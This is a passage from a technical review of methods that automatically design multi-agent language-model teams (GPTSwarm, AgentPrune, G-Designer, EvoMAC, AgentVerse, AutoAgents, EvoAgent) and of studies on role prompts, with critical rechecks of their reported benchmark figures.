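The 12.5% row is a control, because the learned graphs had about as many links (33 on average) as random graphs with that link probability. The learned graphs scored 6.5 points higher than the control. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the gain isn't only due to having more links, but that gap is about one standard error of the difference. Connecting the agents at random gives most of the improvement over separate agents. Training and scoring also used the same 20 puzzles.

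With GPT-4-Turbo in place of GPT-3.5, one of the learned swarms reached 80.0%, compared with 66.8% for Tree of Thoughts alone. The swarm used about 21 million tokens and Tree of Thoughts 3.5 million, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Zhou and colleagues later found that GPTSwarm's graph learning did more to save computation than to raise accuracy.

*GPTSwarm* also reports good results on GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, but those swarms used neither form of optimisation.

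### AgentPrune: removing redundant messages

GPTSwarm searches for a good set of links between agents, whereas AgentPrune starts with existing links and removes the unnecessary ones. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AgentPrune, found that teams often perform better with fewer messages. Randomly removing 10% to 30% of the links among four fully connected GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on MMLU by up to 2.83 points.

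AgentPrune distinguishes *spatial* links, which carry messages within one round of conversation, from *temporal* links, which carry answers from the previous round into the current one. For instance, the checker could stop reading the solver's old attempts and still receive the new one. AgentPrune gives every existing link a trainable score.

AgentPrune trains with the same policy gradient as GPTSwarm, but adds a penalty that favours low-rank score matrices, which consist of a few repeating patterns. For example, every agent might receive messages mainly from the same two others. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty because low-rank graphs were harder to attack in earlier research. After a short training phase, on as few as five or ten questions, AgentPrune deletes a fixed percentage of the lowest-scoring links in one step, and the graph then stays fixed.

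They applied AgentPrune to AutoGen and GPTSwarm, with five GPT-4 agents in each team. The savings below come from the paper's token counts.

| System and benchmark | Prompt tokens before | Prompt tokens after | Saved | Accuracy before and after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, MMLU | 486,034 | 349,583 | 28.1% | 82.13 → 82.78 |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 492,273 | 315,105 | 36.0% | 85.41 → 86.65 |
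| AutoGen, GSM8K | 4,327,740 | 3,791,251 | 12.4% | 90.06 → 92.85 |
| GPTSwarm, MMLU | 3,055,230 | 990,312 | 67.6% | 83.98 → 83.05 |
| GPTSwarm, HumanEval | 2,736,136 | 745,617 | 72.7% | 84.49 → 84.96 |
| GPTSwarm, GSM8K | 14,005,945 | 3,526,035 | 74.8% | 89.74 → 90.58 |

The abstract gives a range of 28.1% to 72.8%. The published percentages for GSM8K, 40.1% and 60.6%, don't match the counts beside them, and by those counts the range is 12.4% to 74.8%. The accuracy of unpruned GPTSwarm on HumanEval is 84.49% here but 88.49% in the paper's main comparison. If the higher figure is right, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

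These figures cover only the text that the agents read. After pruning, AutoGen's agents wrote slightly more on HumanEval and 16% more on GSM8K, so the overall saving was smaller. Zhang and colleagues recommend AgentPrune for teams of more than three agents with reasonably dense communication, which rules out the maths team.

Removing messages can also protect a team when its agents' role prompts are tampered with. On MMLU, tampering reduced a fully connected team's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.4%, but the pruned version's only from 84.7% to 83.9%.

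### G-Designer: a graph for each question

GPTSwarm and AgentPrune each learn a single set of numbers, one per link. G-Designer, by largely the same group as AgentPrune, trains a neural network that generates a graph for each question. It turns the question and the role descriptions into vectors, and adds the question to the graph as a *task node* connected to every agent. A graph neural network then updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours. For each pair of agents, the network computes the strength of a link from the vectors of the sender, the receiver and the task.

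This first draft usually has too many links, so a second stage removes some of them while keeping the graph close to an *anchor*, a simple chain such as manager to programmer to reviewer. A person or a language model can supply the anchor.

Training again uses policy gradients, with ten sampled graphs per step, but it adjusts the network's weights, so what the network learns from one question can change the graph for another. Training on 40 or 80 questions is enough. For the simple programming task of measuring a string's length, the network used only two of its five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer.

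With five GPT-4 agents, G-Designer averaged 89.84% over six benchmarks, compared with 87.32% for GPTSwarm. The token counts for GSM8K show where it saved:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training tokens | Run-time tokens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every agent connected | 86.4 | None | 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| DyLAN | 88.1 | 9.6 million | 13 million | 22 million |
| GPTSwarm | 89.7 | 5.5 million | 8.4 million | 14 million |
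| G-Designer | 95.0 | 0.27 million | 8.2 million | 8.5 million |

G-Designer used 39% fewer tokens than GPTSwarm overall, but only 2% fewer at run time. Nearly all of the saving came from training, so the percentage saved would shrink as the system answered more questions. The abstract's reported saving of up to 95.33%, on HumanEval, is far from typical. However, the difference between the two systems grows with team size. With 20 agents, G-Designer used 6.11% of GPTSwarm's prompt tokens and scored 2.44 points higher.

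The task node seems to matter most. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.0% to 90.3%, close to GPTSwarm's 89.7%. Removing the anchor lowered it by only 0.3 points. So most of G-Designer's advantage on these problems probably comes from fitting the graph to the question.

### EvoMAC: rebuilding the team from error messages

EvoMAC, a system for writing software, learns from error messages, as GEPA does. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, compare the process to backpropagation, the algorithm that passes errors backwards through a neural network, but every "gradient" in EvoMAC is a piece of text. For each task, the system works as follows:

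1. An organiser agent splits the requirements into subtasks, creates a coding agent for each one and works out which subtasks depend on others.
2. A separate team writes tests from the same requirements.
3. The coding team writes the program, and the computer runs it against the tests.
4. A "gradient agent" reads the results and works out which subtasks are finished, which agents caused errors and what is missing.
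5. An "updating agent" removes the agents that have finished, adds suggested fixes to the prompts of those at fault, creates agents for missing subtasks and rearranges the order of work.

The system then repeats steps 3 to 5. It does all this at run time and starts over with each new task, so it has no separate training phase.

The main benchmark has 53 small websites and games with 616 automatic checks. All scores below are percentages obtained with GPT-4o mini. ChatDev, the strongest competing system on most of the new tasks, is a hand-designed team of agents modelled on a software company.

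| Task | Single agent | ChatDev | EvoMAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites, basic checks | 62.90 | 62.67 | 89.38 |
| Websites, advanced checks | 44.40 | 43.45 | 65.05 |
| Games, basic checks | 42.76 | 53.63 | 77.54 |
| Games, advanced checks | 30.10 | 32.26 | 51.60 |
| HumanEval | 88.41 | 70.73 | 94.51 |

Much of this gain comes from running tests on the code. When Hu and colleagues replaced the test runs with a language model that criticised the code, EvoMAC's score fell from 90.75% to 78.08% on the basic website checks and from 77.54% to 55.80% on the basic game checks. With test runs but only one coding agent and one testing agent, EvoMAC still scored 80.82% and 71.73%. A single agent without the loop of testing and revision scored 63.70% and 42.76%, so the loop accounts for more of the improvement than the size of the teams does.

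Hu and colleagues report no token savings, and several rounds of rewriting probably use more tokens than one pass. The approach also assumes that writing a good test is easier than solving the task. This is plausible for software, where a test is often an input and its expected output, but in the pencil problem the expected output is the answer itself, so writing the test requires solving the problem.

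### A rerun on a newer model

The strongest rerun of GPTSwarm in 2026 uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPTSwarm with its own method, DMoA, on nine benchmarks covering maths, code, general knowledge, web questions and medical diagnosis. Trainable methods got 40 to 80 training questions.

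| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 74.22 |
| Every agent connected | 78.57 |
| Random graph | 78.87 |
| GPTSwarm | 81.50 |
| G-Designer | 83.30 |
| DMoA | 89.38 |

GPTSwarm still improves on the plain model, but a random graph gives nearly two thirds of the same gain. Learning which links to use adds another 2.6 points, and drawing a graph for each question adds 1.8 more.

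DMoA chooses which agents to run at each step instead of fixing a graph in advance. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, makes the choice from a numerical summary of the latest answers. It trains on the agents' confidence, measured by how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. This signal needs no answer key and is available for every agent at every step. But a confident agent can be wrong, and collecting the signal means running all the agents in the pool during training.

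The size of the gains is hard to trust, because the plain models score surprisingly low. In the same paper, GPT-5.2 solves 79.32% of HumanEval and gpt-oss-120b 73.28%, while the much older GPT-4o mini solved 88.41% as a single agent in the EvoMAC experiments. Some of the multi-agent systems' gains may therefore come from correcting a poor prompt or answer format in the plain setup.

### Sparse scores, frozen graphs and ready-made agents

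Wu and colleagues argue that learning from final scores converges poorly because the optimiser gets only one score per run and has only dozens of runs to learn from. The problem grows with the number of agents. In GPTSwarm's MMLU test, fourteen agents had 196 candidate links. Every link in a sampled graph gets the same score, so a useless link can be kept because it appeared alongside a useful one.

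Graphs from later design methods may also contain useless links. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deletes links at random from G-Designer's graphs and argues that such methods give little insight into which links make a team succeed. Its tool estimates each link's effect by running the team repeatedly. Keeping only the links that matter improved the balance between accuracy and the amount of communication for several design methods across six benchmarks.

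*Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) points out another weakness of GPTSwarm, that it produces a single static graph. *Waggle* (2026) reran GPTSwarm this way, choosing one graph on development cases and freezing it for the evaluation. AgentPrune also ends with one fixed graph per task set.

According to *PRISM* (2026), research had moved by late 2026 towards generators that build a graph for each query, as G-Designer does. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) notes that most of these methods search from scratch at query time, which adds tokens to every answer. *PRISM* also found that one such generator produced an increasingly narrow range of graphs as it continued training on successful examples. Trained methods don't necessarily work on new kinds of task either. In *GoAgent*'s (2026) experiments,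 AgentPrune and G-Designer each needed separate training for every dataset.

Most of these methods, like DyLAN, also depend on agents written in advance. GPTSwarm connects the agents it is given, and GPT-4 wrote the profiles for AgentPrune and G-Designer before training began. ARG-Designer, a successor to G-Designer, is more flexible. As *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) explains, it adds agents one at a time and chooses each role to suit the question and the graph so far, but the roles still come from a fixed pool. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for DMoA. EvoMAC is the exception, because its organiser writes new agents for each task.

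## Generating agent roles: AgentVerse, AutoAgents and EvoAgent

AgentVerse, AutoAgents and EvoAgent also write new agents for each task, including tasks outside software. A language model reads the task and writes role descriptions, each of which goes into the prompt of a new agent. This happens at run time, so none of the three needs training questions. All three rest on the assumption that a role description makes the base model better at the role, which recent experiments only partly support.

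### AgentVerse: a recruiter and an evaluator

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, modelled their system on the way human groups solve problems. It works in four stages:

1. **Recruitment.** A model acting as the recruiter, much like a human-resources manager, reads the goal and writes a set of expert descriptions. Each one becomes the prompt of an agent.
2. **Decision.** The experts discuss the task and settle on an answer or a plan.
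3. **Execution.** Agents carry out the decision, for instance by running code or searching the web.
4. **Evaluation.** A person or another model compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator's written feedback goes back to the recruiter, which can change the team for the next round.

The discussion in the second stage takes one of two forms. In the *horizontal* structure, all the agents share and revise proposals, which the system then combines, for example by summarising them. In the *vertical* structure, one agent (the solver) proposes an answer and the others review it. The solver keeps revising until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out. Chen, Su and colleagues used the vertical structure for maths, code and writing, which need a single answer, and the horizontal one for tasks with tools, where the agents have to divide the work.

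For the pencil problem, the recruiter might write "You are a primary-school maths teacher" for the solver and "You are an accountant who checks figures" for the reviewer. The solver answers 3, the accountant points out that 14 × 12 is 168, and the solver changes its answer to 13. If the accountant missed the mistake but the evaluator caught it, the recruiter would receive feedback about the multiplication and might choose a different agent.

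Chen, Su and colleagues set the size of the team themselves instead of leaving it to the recruiter. They used four experts for dialogue, writing and code, and two or three for tool use. They used only two for maths because extra reviewers made more wrong criticisms, which led the solver to wrong answers.

AgentVerse compares three settings. "CoT" (chain of thought) is one agent that reasons step by step. "Solo" is the full framework with a single expert in the decision stage, and "Group" has several. The models are the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and all scores are percentages.

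| Task | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 Solo | GPT-3.5 Group | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 Solo | GPT-4 Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing with required concepts | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School maths | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
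| HumanEval (code) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

On HumanEval's 164 problems, GPT-4 solved 137 alone, 143 as a single agent in the framework and 146 with a group. Two thirds of the gain therefore came without discussion between agents. Some of it probably came from testing, because in the GPT-4 runs an extra agent wrote unit tests and the evaluator saw the results. GPT-3.5, which had no such agent, solved only one more problem in the framework than alone.

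The same pattern is stronger in the writing task, where the model has to work 20 given concepts into a paragraph and an automatic check passes any missing ones to the evaluator. This raised GPT-3.5's score by 17 points with one expert, and adding more experts lowered it slightly.

In maths, the GPT-3.5 group scored 80.8%, below the single expert's 82.4%. Chen, Su and colleagues found that an agent with the right answer would sometimes give it up after wrong feedback from another, and they traced about 10% of the errors to this. The scores are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test of 250 problems. If so, about five of the group's 48 errors arose this way, enough to explain the gap of four problems. They didn't see the same behaviour in GPT-4 agents, although the GPT-4 group also scored two problems below the single expert.

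AgentVerse's advantage over a single agent was largest on tasks with tools. Chen, Su and colleagues wrote ten requests that each needed at least two tools, and judged the answers by hand. AgentVerse completed nine and a single ReAct agent completed three. One request asked for the rules of the 24-point game, a tested program that solves it and some similar games. An AgentVerse agent left out the similar games, the evaluator flagged the omission, and the agents added them in the next round. The ReAct agent never provided them. In six of its seven failures, it missed part of the request and stopped early, a mistake that an evaluator could have caught whether or not the team included experts.

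Chen, Su and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too narrow to show what a group of agents adds. When they asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, a single agent gave basic suggestions such as finding an optimal location, while the group suggested studying the soil to make sure the tanks would be stable. Later tests of role prompts found the same kind of extra detail, along with some drawbacks.

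### AutoAgents: criticising the team before it starts

AgentVerse's evaluator sees a team's work only after the team has done it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *AutoAgents*, added an earlier check, in which fixed agents criticise the roles and the plan:

1. A planner writes a list of agents and a numbered plan that assigns each step to one or more of them.
2. An agent observer checks that every role is complete and suits the task, and looks for duplicate or missing roles.
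3. A plan observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps together would finish the task.
4. The planner revises the team and the plan, for up to three rounds.

For each role, the planner writes a profile, a goal and constraints, a longer description of the agent's expertise, and suggestions for doing the work. It also gives each agent only a few tools from a fixed set, because Chen, Dong and colleagues expected agents with too many tools to get confused about which to use.

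A fourth fixed agent, the action observer, then runs the plan by assigning the steps, checking the results and changing the plan if necessary. It also picks out the earlier results each step needs, so agents don't have to read the whole history. An agent working alone can revise its output up to five times, and agents that share a step take turns.

Asked to build Tetris, the planner proposed only programmers when it had no observers. After criticism, it added experts in game design, interface design and testing.

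The main quantitative test was Trivia Creative Writing, in which the model writes a short story that must contain the answers to five or ten quiz questions. For a story based on *How to Train Your Dragon*, the planner created a sports historian, a mountaineering historian, a film historian, an exploration historian and a "story weaver". The score is the percentage of answers that appear in the stories, with 100 stories each for the five-question and ten-question versions. All methods ran on GPT-4.

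| Method | Five questions | Ten questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.3 |

The "10% improvement" that Chen, Dong and colleagues report for AutoAgents is relative to the plain prompt's score, and amounts to 7 or 8 percentage points. Solo Performance Prompting, which asks one model to play several experts in a single conversation, achieved most of the same gain. AutoAgents got about ten more answers right than Solo Performance Prompting out of 500 in the first test, and six more out of 1,000 in the second, but it used many more model calls.

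AutoAgents also reports scores with parts of the system removed, on 20 stories with 100 questions in all. The full system scored 90%. It scored 87% without the observers, 87% without self-revision, 88% without shared steps and 89% without the selected memory. Each percentage point is one quiz answer, so these differences are too small to show which parts matter. The plain prompt's 74.6% in the same comparison is its score on the full test, since 100 questions can only give whole percentages. The reported gain of 20.6% on this sample therefore compares scores on different sets of questions.

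On MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, a GPT-4-based judge preferred AutoAgents' answer to plain GPT-4's in 76.3% of cases, and human volunteers preferred it in 62.5%. The volunteers' instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, which helps a system that collects material from several experts.

Chen, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the roles AutoAgents generates differ mainly in prompts and tools, and that this doesn't bring out real differences between experts. They also found that AutoAgents adapts poorly to models weaker than GPT-4.

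### EvoAgent: growing a team from one agent

AgentVerse and AutoAgents both fit their generated agents into a human-designed pipeline. *EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2025) is meant to start from any existing agent and build a team around it. It treats the agent's settings, such as its role, skills and prompt, as the traits that evolve.

The stages have the same names as in EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, but the operations are looser:

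1. The initial agent answers the request.
2. In *crossover*, a language model looks at this result and works out which skills need improving. In *mutation*, it makes the new agent different from the earlier ones. One prompt asks for both, and the output is a description of a new expert that begins "You are".
3. In *selection*, another call reads the description and keeps the expert if it doesn't duplicate an earlier one and seems able to help.
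4. Each new expert answers the same request, and the model merges its answer with the current result. It may reject the expert's answer.

The system can repeat steps 2 to 4 any number of times. Yuan and colleagues write EvoAgent($N$, $T$) for $N$ new experts in each of $T$ rounds, and most of their experiments use EvoAgent(1, 3). Selection depends on a model's assessment of a paragraph of text, since the procedure never scores experts against known answers.

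In the paper's main example, a user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400, with pet-friendly accommodation. The initial agent's plan for the first day includes a restaurant, a SkyWheel ride and a room, but no flight, and the room isn't marked as pet-friendly. EvoAgent then generates an accommodation agent, a transport agent and a hotel agent. The selection step discards the hotel agent because it duplicates the accommodation agent. The accommodation agent's plan has a pet-friendly apartment, while the transport agent's plan has a flight number but keeps the original room. The merged plan includes both the flight and the apartment.

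Yuan and colleagues compared EvoAgent with AgentVerse and AutoAgents on logic puzzles, Trivia Creative Writing and Codenames, a game in which the model uses a hint to pick target words from a list. All scores are percentages.

| Base model and task | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | AgentVerse | AutoAgents | EvoAgent(1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B, logic | 4.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 35.5 |
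| Llama-2-13B, writing | 28.0 | 46.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, Codenames | 0.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5, logic | 48.0 | 47.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5, writing | 56.2 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Codenames | 76.3 | 71.1 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4, logic | 60.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4, writing | 75.4 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4, Codenames | 79.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 84.5 |

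EvoAgent scored highest in every row. AgentVerse and AutoAgents helped GPT-4 but did worse than step-by-step reasoning on all three tasks with Llama-2-13B, and they lowered GPT-3.5's Codenames score by more than 20 points. EvoAgent may be safer for weak models because it keeps the initial agent's answer and revises it gradually.

Gains were smaller on harder tasks. On TravelPlanner, a set of 180 travel requests like the one above, the share of GPT-4 plans that met every condition rose from 2.2% to 7.2%, or from 4 plans to 13. No other model got above 1.7%. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where the system created a new specialist at every step, GPT-4's average score rose from 27.97 to 30.42. Most of that gain came from the shortest tasks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that longer contexts weaken a multi-agent system.

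They also tested whether the new agents themselves caused the improvement. The next table gives average pass rates on TravelPlanner for GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. "Common sense" covers unstated rules for a sensible plan, and "user's conditions" covers explicit ones such as the budget.

| Variant | Common sense (%) | User's conditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent alone | 59.5 | 13.7 |
| Initial agent writes three plans at once, then a final one | 61.4 | 10.7 |
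| New experts only give advice | 61.7 | 8.4 |
| Initial agent rewrites its own prompt three times | 63.0 | 13.8 |
| EvoAgent(1, 3) | 68.9 | 14.0 |

Adding separate experts improved the plans' common sense more than giving the same agent a better prompt did, but made almost no difference to how well the plans met the user's conditions. There is no comparison with the same loop using three extra agents without expert descriptions, so the gain could come from the expertise in the prompts or simply from three more attempts at the plan.

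### Does the description add expertise?

DyLAN's designers doubted that a role description adds ability, and several groups have since tested this on single models.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, ran nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. Some of their expert prompts were fixed, such as "expert in biology". For others, a language model read each question and wrote a suitable expert at one of three levels, for example "history", "ancient history" or "Minoan civilization". This is close to what AgentVerse's recruiter does. They measured the advantage of a persona $p$ on a task $T$ as

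$$\mathrm{Adv}(p,T)=M(p,T)-M(\varnothing,T),$$

where $M$ is accuracy and $\varnothing$ means a prompt with no persona. If a model gets 70% of chemistry questions right without a persona and 72% as a chemist, the advantage is 2 points.

The experts helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from giving Llama-3.1-70B moderately specialised experts, which improved its performance on 37% of the tasks and harmed it on none. Very specialised experts made Gemma-2-27B worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved. More specialised or better-educated personas didn't reliably score higher, so a recruiter can't count on a leading expert on ceiling functions to do better than a mathematician.

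Irrelevant details did more harm. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models a name, such as Gustavo or Larissa, or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst cases. Their measure uses the worst result across several names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect, but such details shouldn't affect a maths answer at all. Generated profiles can easily contain them, and MetaGPT's profiles include a name by design. Instructions meant to make the models more robust worked only for the largest ones.

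Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, tested personas on difficult academic benchmarks. Telling a model it was a world-class physics expert did not reliably improve its accuracy, and expertise in the wrong subject sometimes lowered it. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered it too. So personas do affect models, but they reduce accuracy more easily than they improve it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that personas matter less today than people expected when the models were first released.

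A role might change more than accuracy on questions with one right answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and ran each one with and without the role. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. The table gives the role's effect on scores, in percentage points, for five of their eight models.

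| Model | Following the constraints | Expert depth | Complete procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |

With a role, most of the eight models gave deeper and more complete answers, but all eight became much worse at following the constraints. The result on constraints is more reliable because a program checked them, whereas a Qwen model judged depth and completeness. However, judges from three other model families also found gains on a sample of 200 pairs, and the Qwen judge agreed fairly well with three human raters. The depth gains were largest for the four Qwen models and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

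One example from the study helps explain the gains. A user asked for a method, with Python code, to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction program. When the prompt added "as a data scientist", the answer covered the small number of septic patients in the data and ways to explain each prediction to clinicians. It also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. A data scientist wouldn't be expected to have this medical knowledge. It was already in the model, and the role probably prompted a more thorough answer. Ji and colleagues take a similar view, that a role shapes how the model interprets the task and what counts as a useful answer.

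Thoroughness also led to unsupported details. Of those that Ji and colleagues examined, about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. This effect of thoroughness disappeared once they adjusted for answer length, so it seems to come from models writing more. Answer length did not explain the broken constraints.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, an earlier study from May 2026, found a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions. It compared no role, a generic expert and two ways of automatically picking one of 38 expert roles. Roles added depth but reduced clarity, and they worked best for requests for advice, and in medicine and psychology. A better way of choosing the role improved the answers but did not remove the trade-off, so a better recruiter probably wouldn't either.

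Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas helped with tasks such as safety and tone but harmed knowledge recall. According to Search Engine Journal, the models most heavily trained to follow instructions gained the most in safety and tone and lost the most accuracy.

Breaking a constraint can do more damage in a team than in a chat, because another agent or a program has to read the output. If the summariser in the maths team becomes a "distinguished professor of mathematics" and adds a paragraph of explanation to the number, a strict grader will mark the answer wrong.

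### Roles as a way to divide the work

Generated roles could be useful even if they add no knowledge, because a role can determine which part of the job an agent does, which tools it has and what it reads. In AutoAgents, each agent gets its own tools and only the earlier results it needs. DyLAN's selection of agents with tools also suggests that roles can be useful in this way.

*OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) carries this idea further. Each agent has its own base model, prompt, skills and tools, and it calls another agent the way it would use a tool. The second agent does the job and returns its solution, so the first doesn't have to read every web page or failed attempt along the way. This is a clear advantage for a long search or a large piece of software, even if the second agent is no better at anything than the first.

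The benefit should be smaller on short tasks. All the quiz questions for a trivia story fit easily into one prompt, and Solo Performance Prompting came close to AutoAgents on this task with a single model and no division of tools or context. Assigning four agents the role of historian also adds no knowledge of history if they all use the same base model.

A direct test of whether descriptions of expertise help would delete only those sentences and keep the team's subtasks, tools and messages. If the scores stayed the same, the division of work would explain the gains. The main experiments on AgentVerse, AutoAgents and EvoAgent do not include this test. AgentVerse compares one expert with several, which changes the number of agents, and AutoAgents' ablations leave the role descriptions in place.

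### Overlap, unchecked roles and cost

Language models tend to generate experts that duplicate earlier ones, such as EvoAgent's hotel and accommodation agents, and this duplication matters more in larger teams. When Yuan and colleagues generated two experts per round instead of one, without the selection step, the common-sense pass rate fell from 68.9% to 62.8%. With selection it was 67.0%, still no better than one expert per round. On Trivia Creative Writing, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the later agents were too similar.

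Checking descriptions catches duplicates, but it can't show whether an agent performs as described. In some runs without the selection step, EvoAgent assigned a nutritionist to plan a trip. The resulting plan had so much detail about meals that it exceeded the model's context window, and the system produced no final plan. Reading the description might have caught that mismatch, but it wouldn't reveal, for example, whether an accountant agent can multiply. AutoAgents' observers also judge roles by their descriptions, and AgentVerse's evaluator judges the team's result without measuring what each agent contributed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never manually evaluated the agents EvoAgent generated. Unlike DyLAN, none of the three methods tries its agents out first.

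Each new expert also makes a request slower and more expensive. EvoAgent(1, 3) needs at least ten calls per request: one for the first answer, then three for each expert to write its description, answer the request and merge the answers. With three experts per round and a check on each, the total is about 31. On TravelPlanner, that larger team met slightly more of the user's conditions (15.8% against 14.0%) but slightly fewer of the common-sense ones (66.8% against 68.9%).

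Yuan and colleagues also timed the methods on Llama-3.1-70B, running on eight graphics cards:

| Method | Logic puzzles (%) | Time (seconds) | Codenames (%) | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 50.0 | 318 | 64.3 | 168 |
| AgentVerse | 60.0 | 1,056 | 68.9 | 824 |
| AutoAgents | 61.5 | 989 | 68.4 | 770 |
| EvoAgent | 67.0 | 1,061 | 74.6 | 859 |

The three systems took three to five times as long as a plain prompt. EvoAgent got the most for it.

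Newer methods use feedback from actual runs to decide which agents to keep. *EvoMAS* (2026) evolves whole team configurations, including the roles, the prompts, each agent's base model and the communication graph. It starts from a pool of existing configurations and uses records of each run to guide mutation and crossover. According to the conference listing for the paper, *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, EvoMAS scored 10.5 points higher than EvoAgent on a set of reasoning tasks and 7.1 points higher on WorkBench, a test of office tasks with tools. EvoMAS uses more computation at run time to get better answers, so it suits tasks where accuracy matters more than speed.

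## What each method automates and what it leaves fixed

The February 2025 categories group methods by the part of an agent system they mainly change. Most methods also change something else, and all leave several decisions to a person. The table below shows which choices seven of the methods automate. "Yes" means that software makes the choice, "No" means that a person does, and "Partly" means that software makes part of it.

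| Method | Instructions | Demonstrations | Roles | Number of agents | Communication graph | Base model | Tools | When | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoPrompt | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Design time | Accuracy on labelled examples |
| PromptBreeder | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Design time | Accuracy on training questions |
| DSPy | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Design time | A metric on the final output |
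| GPTSwarm | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Design time | Score of the final answer |
| DyLAN | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Both | Agents' ratings, agreement, a ranker |
| AgentVerse | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Per query | Written criticism of the result |
| EvoAgent | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Per query | A model's judgement |

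The columns for base model and tools are almost empty, and none of the three categories covers either. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced EvoFlow, object that earlier methods usually choose one model for all agents in advance. EvoFlow can swap models, for instance when a small one fails to break a problem into subtasks. Leaving the model fixed may affect results. Yue and colleagues cite OneFlow, a 2026 system in which a single agent plays every role and reproduces some of a team's gains, provided all the roles share one base model.

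### The contested entries

The EvoFlow paper has a similar table with columns for prompts, topology, profiles, base model and adaptation to query difficulty. It covers four of the seven methods (AgentVerse, GPTSwarm, EvoAgent and EvoPrompt) and marks GPTSwarm with a cross for prompts. However, Zhuge and colleagues present GPTSwarm as two optimisers, one for the links and one for the prompts inside the nodes, and Wu and colleagues listed both edges and prompts as its target when they reran it in 2026. The cross is therefore wrong for GPTSwarm's design but closer to accurate for the original experiments, where the improver added worked examples and left the instructions unchanged. For this reason, this report's table has "Partly" for GPTSwarm under instructions and "Yes" under demonstrations. It also has "Partly" under the number of agents because GPTSwarm removes agents that end up with no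 links.

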